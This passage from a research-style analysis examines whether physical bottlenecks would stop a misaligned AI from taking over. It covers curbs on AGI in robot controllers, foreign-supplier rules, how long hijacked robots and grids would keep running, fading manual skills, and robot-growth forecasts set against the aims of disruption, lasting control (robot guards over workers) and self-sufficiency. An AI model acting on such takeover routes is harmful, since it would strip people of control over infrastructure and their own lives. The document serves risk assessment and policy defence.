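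One of their options is to keep AGI out of the software that directly controls mobile robots, vehicles and drones. The controllers would use narrower AI that could navigate and do the machine's job but little else. AGI could help create this narrower AI, but it could not build or download a controller unless a person authorised and supervised the work.

Such a ban would leave a hijacker with less intelligence on board, which would matter most after people cut the connection. It would not stop a general AI from giving orders to many narrow controllers, much as a dispatch system tells taxis where to go. Complying might also become more expensive, because manufacturers that did so would sell worse robots if general models keep beating specialised ones at handling objects, as they did in the two studies that Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite. Inspectors would also have to decide which models counted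 as AGI, which experts define differently.

The preference for specialised machines is easier to apply. It comes from a cybersecurity principle called least functionality, which is to give a system only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never needs to grip anything would have no hands, and its computer would be just powerful enough for its task. Manufacturers would have to justify any added ability. These limits still hold if the robot is hijacked, but buyers might need several machines to do the work of one humanoid.

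Vermeer and colleagues admit that nearly all of these restrictions, if not all, would have economic costs. Bans would also be hard to enforce with so many robots to inspect, and a company could obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. They recommend setting up dedicated institutions, like those that regulate aviation, while robot designs are still cheap to change.

Experts surveyed for another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, doubted that governments would do much soon. The 24 US specialists rated 11 kinds of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They were pessimistic about most of the measures and became more so as the rounds went on.

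### Rules aimed at foreign states

Governments have moved faster against foreign suppliers, mainly Chinese ones. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule that restricts Chinese software in connected vehicles. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford had to ask permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. The car also receives software there, according to Bea's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026).

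A bill in Congress would go further, restricting vehicles and software linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from 2027, and connectivity hardware from 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). Four lawmakers announced a deal on it in early December 2026, but neither chamber had passed the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), is mainly about jobs, unfair trade and data collection.

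Drones face similar limits. New foreign-made drones are on the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) list of equipment that the agency may not approve for sale. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models with earlier approval can stay on the market. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to end imports and marketing of approved drones and parts from nine companies, though owners could keep flying the drones they had, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Another proposal, reported in Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US*, would cover foreign drones with laser sensors and possibly those that can fly in swarms. Like RAND's approach, it would restrict abilities, but it would not apply to American drones with the same abilities.

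The IEA reports that the European Commission has restricted EU funding for solar, wind and storage projects that use inverters from China and three other "high-risk" countries. Euronews reported in September 2026 that the Commission was keeping its 1 November deadline. The restrictions probably won't affect most rooftop systems, although *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) describes advice to extend curbs to the whole solar market. Changing supplier would add just under 2 per cent to the cost of a large solar project and about 20 per cent to that of some kinds of home system.

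Most of these rules would do little to hinder a misaligned AI, because it could be working inside an approved supplier. A smaller market share for Huawei would reduce the harm that one company's servers could do, but only if its customers moved to several suppliers rather than one.

Rules on remote control itself would help more. Since May 2025 Lithuania has restricted the remote control of inverters, and since May 2026 its rules have covered existing installations, some of which need new equipment to comply. Lithuania was worried about China, but a barrier between a manufacturer's servers and its inverters could also block an AI that had taken over those servers. The isolation guidance would help for the same reason, although it is meant mainly to protect against hostile states and criminals. *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, from ASD's ACSC,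 says that advanced AI makes such attackers more capable.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners comes closer to addressing the problem of authorised access, but it is only advice, and owners still decide how much control to hand over.

China, however, will require new cars with advanced driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring and remote management, according to Kong (2026), *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten*. This could help the authorities stop a dangerous car, but it would also give every such car a remote connection that an AI could exploit.

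### How long seized machines would last

People might not have to stop every machine themselves, because some would run out of power. Robotaxis need somebody to plug them in, so most would run out of charge within a day or two if depot workers stayed away. Small drones would stay in the air for only minutes.

Robots that can charge themselves would still eventually break. If an AI seized 10,000 humanoids that each worked 20 hours a day and broke down every 500 hours on average, and nobody repaired them, about 3,000 would still work after a month. About 270 would be left after three months, which is how long Australia wants utilities to be able to hold out. But if they broke down only once every 50,000 hours, more than 9,600 would still work after three months. Every robot maker wants better reliability, which would weaken this protection.

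The need for charging and maintenance would limit an AI less if it controlled equipment that does not move. A circuit breaker or an inverter can work for years with little attention, so an AI that controlled a grid would not lose it because batteries ran flat. Machines also run down only if people stop looking after them. Depot workers who had not heard that their cars had been hijacked, or did not believe it, would keep plugging them in. An AI might also threaten or pay some workers to continue.

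### Whether people will still know how

Manual operation works only while people remember how to do it, as Ukraine's electricity workers did in 2015. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company switched some production lines to manual operation, and in some places retired workers came back to help. A plant that had run automatically for 40 years would have few people left who knew how to run it manually, and one that opened fully automated would have none.

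Skills do not all fade at the same rate. In 2014 a NASA-led team tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. Most could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, they may remember how to open a valve but not which one to open. If an AI had made those decisions for years, there might be nobody left who knew how to make them.

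Some machines have no manual controls. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds cars without a steering wheel, so a police officer could not drive one off the road as the officer in Austin did with a Waymo. Designers could keep basic manual controls, and employers could hold regular drills, but both cost money every year and may never be needed, so companies that automate to save on labour have an obvious reason to cut them.

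## On what timescale the bottleneck could weaken

As software-controlled machines spread, an AI would have more of them to use, and fewer people would remember how to manage without them. How soon this weakens the bottleneck depends on whether the AI aims to cause disruption, gain lasting control or become self-sufficient, so a single date for all three would be misleading.

### How fast the numbers are growing

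Any two counts from the same series give a doubling time:

doubling time = time between the counts × log 2 ÷ log (later count ÷ earlier count)

Waymo has the clearest record for driverless taxis. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company confirmed passing 2,000 cars in September 2025, and it had about 4,000 in October 2026. The International Federation of Robotics estimates the number of industrial robots in use each year. The research firms IDC and Counterpoint Research count humanoid robots separately, and IDC's latest figures are in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

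| Machines | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | From 2,000 to 4,000 in 13 months | 13 months |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% in 2025 | 8 years |
| Humanoids shipped (IDC) | 432% in the year to the first half of 2026 | 5 months |
| Humanoids shipped (Counterpoint) | Nearly 300% over the same period | 6 months |

For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots (TechNode, 2026), while IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). Comparing one firm's count for one year with the other's for a later year can therefore show growth that never happened.

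Growth in humanoid shipments already seems to be slowing. IDC's growth rates imply that makers shipped about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 13,300 in the second, a doubling time of four months. Shipments then rose to nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, a doubling time of between six and seven months. Counterpoint's figures for July to September 2026 imply a doubling time of about eight months.

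The number of industrial robots is growing much more slowly. If yearly installations rise steadily to the 806,000 that the federation forecasts for 2029 and no robot wears out, factories will have about 8 million robots at the end of that year, up from 5 million in 2025.

### One million driverless taxis

Suppose that Waymo meets the target that DiMauro reports, 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and then keeps growing at the same rate:

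1. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 is a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings.
2. Fitting 2.3 doublings into 14 months takes one doubling about every six months.
3. Going from 20,000 to one million is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 more doublings.
4. At six months each, those take 34 months, so Waymo would have a million cars in late 2030.

Small changes to the assumptions move the date by years.

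| Starting point | Doubling time | One million cars |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 at the end of 2027 | 6 months | Late 2030 |
| 20,000 at the end of 2027 | 12 months | Mid-2033 |
| 4,000 in October 2026 | 12 months | Late 2034 |
| 4,000 in October 2026 | 13 months, as observed | Mid-2035 |

The first two rows are based on a plan, and Waymo's recent growth is far too slow to meet it. A recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 3,791 cars as of 20 April 2026, which means Waymo had added about 240 a month since the previous September. Over the next six months it added only about 35 a month, based on a rounded fleet size of 4,000. To meet the plan, it must add more than 1,100 a month.

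Growth has also been uneven because Waymo has had problems on the road. It recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, and the April filing was its second software recall within six months. It also spent much of the summer off the freeways. Hubbard describes a sluggish summer for Waymo's California service, followed by a record 1.5 million rides in September.

### Forecasts that were too early

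Waymo had already announced in March 2018 that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for its service in the first two years of production. When Jaguar delivered the last car in 2025, Waymo had only 1,500 in service, according to *Waymo says it will add 2,000 more robotaxis in 2026*. Other companies missed similar deadlines. Ford, for example, said in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in a ride service by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022.

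Tesla fell further short of its targets. In April 2019 Elon Musk said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it began autonomous rides only in 2025. He also hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) cites Omdia data in which the six largest humanoid makers in 2025 were all Chinese. The third largest, UBTech, shipped about 1,000 robots, so Tesla must have shipped fewer, although robots it kept for its own use may not count as shipments.

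Rodney Brooks has a better record. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, mostly that something would not happen before a given year. He reviewed them in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that robots would not help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He now thinks even that was too optimistic, because he has seen no robot do any of these tasks reliably. Such work takes strength, touch and judgement, as does much of the repair work an AI would need done.

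However, it is easier to be right about the earliest year something could happen than about the year it will happen. Brooks has also sometimes been too cautious. He predicted that no major US city would have driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo already offers something very close. Brooks argues that Waymo's service is not what companies promised, because remote staff can step in. He also expected Waymo to reach ten major cities by the end of 2026, but Stumpf reports that it was in 15 by September.

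### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasters have underestimated humanoid robot shipments. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted yearly shipments would reach 38,000 in 2030. By Omdia's own count, shipments passed 10,000 in 2025, two years earlier than it had forecast. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026.

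Newer forecasts also soon looked too low. In I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, the research firm TrendForce expected China's humanoid robot output to nearly double in 2026, but IDC found that shipments in China rose more than fivefold in the first half of the year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) put world shipments in 2030 at more than 510,000. Five months later, IDC raised the figure to more than 750,000.

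Waymo has also beaten a target. In 2025 it planned to have 3,500 cars during 2026, and it had more by April.

Solar power is the best-known case of growth beating forecasts. Yearly installations kept rising during years when the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed them levelling off. Brooks (2017) lists solar among the technologies that disappointed people at first and later exceeded the original expectations.

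A solar panel is useful once connected, but a robot also needs the skill to do a job. Solar is therefore a better guide to how quickly factories could produce robots than to when robots could replace people. This fits the record for robots, where forecasters were too optimistic about how soon machines would master whole jobs but underestimated how many machines people would buy before then.

Lee said fast growth in humanoid sales would change his mind, and sales are growing fast. But 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 still went to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres. That was down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. If both shares apply worldwide, all other buyers took about 7,700 humanoids in those six months, compared with 2,900 in the whole of 2025. Some of the 7,700 were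 small companions for children, so the increase is only weak evidence that companies are replacing manual workers.

### What could hold production back

The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, so building a million driverless taxis would not strain car factories. Paying for and running them would be harder. At an assumed $100,000 each, Waymo's next 16,000 cars would cost $1.6 billion, well within the $5 billion it borrowed in 2026. Expanding the fleet from 20,000 to a million would cost $98 billion, before any spending on depots. Hyundai has talked of building "tens of thousands" of cars for Waymo, which is far short of a million.

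Most of the factories needed to make humanoid robots don't exist yet. In the interview that Rodriguez summarises, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests buying car factories and converting them, since cars and robots use similar parts. He expects a superintelligence to learn to operate robots very quickly and thinks producing enough of them would be harder. Binder adds that the machine tools needed to build robots are also in short supply.

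Motors could limit the production of humanoids more than batteries do. If a humanoid uses 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, a million would need 3,000 tonnes, or about 1 per cent of what the world makes in a year. A hundred million would need roughly a whole year's output. The same number of humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would need 200 gigawatt-hours, less than a fifth of the battery capacity that factories now make each year. China makes about nine tenths of the magnets, and in 2025 Musk said that Chinese export controls were affecting Optimus. Motor designers can use less rare-earth material, but this usually makes the motors heavier or less powerful.

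Regulators can stop growth for months at a time, as China did when it suspended permits for driverless taxis. Humanoid robots face fewer such decisions while they work behind a factory fence, but LiveNews.co.nz lists safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles to wider use. It also says many humanoids still need people to steer them remotely.

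Electricity supply limits the AI more than the robots. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency named slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as limits on new data centres. A company could build a robot factory in a year but wait longer for the power to run the AI that controls its robots.

### Forecasts that begin with human-level AI

The forecasts above extend present trends or company plans. Others assume an AI that can do everything people can and estimate how quickly it would acquire robots, so they are not directly comparable with IDC's.

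*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, is the best known of these. In it, AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, and companies convert car factories so quickly that they expect to make a million robots a month by mid-2028. IDC estimates that makers shipped about 4,200 humanoids a month in the first half of 2026. If shipments doubled every five months, they would reach a million a month in mid-2029, a year later than in the scenario. The comparison is rough because the scenario's million includes vehicles and assembly equipment.

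Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for superintelligence moved from 2027, when he published the scenario, to 2029 by September 2025. The main reason was an improved model of AI progress. Kokotajlo also cited a METR study in which AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down, although they thought they were working faster. In December 2025 he and his colleagues released another model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than their April model had.

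These revisions concerned software and did not slow the predicted robot build-out. Kokotajlo still expected a superintelligence to create a robot economy within months. He cites grass, which can double in a few weeks, as an upper limit on how fast that economy could later grow. Grass has no supply chain, so its doubling time is weak evidence of how fast factories could double.

Researchers as a group gave much later dates. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two questions are so similar that much of the 69-year gap probably comes from their wording. The survey also predates most of the AI progress that Kokotajlo and Binder discuss.

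| Forecast | Date | Assumes human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|
| IDC: more than 750,000 humanoids shipped in a year | 2030 | No |
| Brooks: dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest | No |
| *AI 2027*: a million robots of all kinds a month | Mid-2028 | Yes |
| Binder: tens of millions of robots | A few years after AGI | Yes |

Binder says that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years' delay in adoption a rounding error compared with that uncertainty. If the first build-out began when AGI arrived and took four years, it would finish in 2034 or 2054.

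### Dates for the three aims

An AI could cause disruption with existing machines, since software already controls circuit breakers, solar inverters and millions of cars. The timing depends mostly on the AI's hacking skill and on what owners let AI control, and both can change within months. More machines would make the effects worse. If Waymo had 20,000 cars spread evenly over its present 15 cities, each city would have about 1,300, slightly more than the San Francisco area has now. A failure like the one in Wuhan could then block roads in all 15 cities at once.

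**Lasting control.** If humanoid shipments grow by the same percentage each year, from 18,000 in 2025 to IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030, makers will have shipped about 1.4 million by the end of 2030. That is more than three times the 400,000 guards an AI would need to watch 20 million workers, at one guard for every 50. The number of robots might therefore stop being the obstacle around 2030, but the robots would still have to work as guards, and today's cannot do so without human help. An AI that governed through existing police and soldiers could gain control sooner, and robot forecasts would not predict that. An army could also connect its existing drones to an AI much faster than it could buy new drones.

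**Self-sufficiency** is the aim with the latest and least certain date. If the stock of humanoid robots kept doubling every 11 months after 2030, the pace implied by IDC's forecast, it would pass 100 million in late 2036. That is close to the date by which Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not, and 40 years before Lee's median. But 100 million is the lower end of the stock Lee has in mind, and he means cheap robots that people can easily repair. At this pace, makers would have to produce about 50 million robots in the final 11 months, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. They would have little reason to build so many unless the robots were good enough to do the work.
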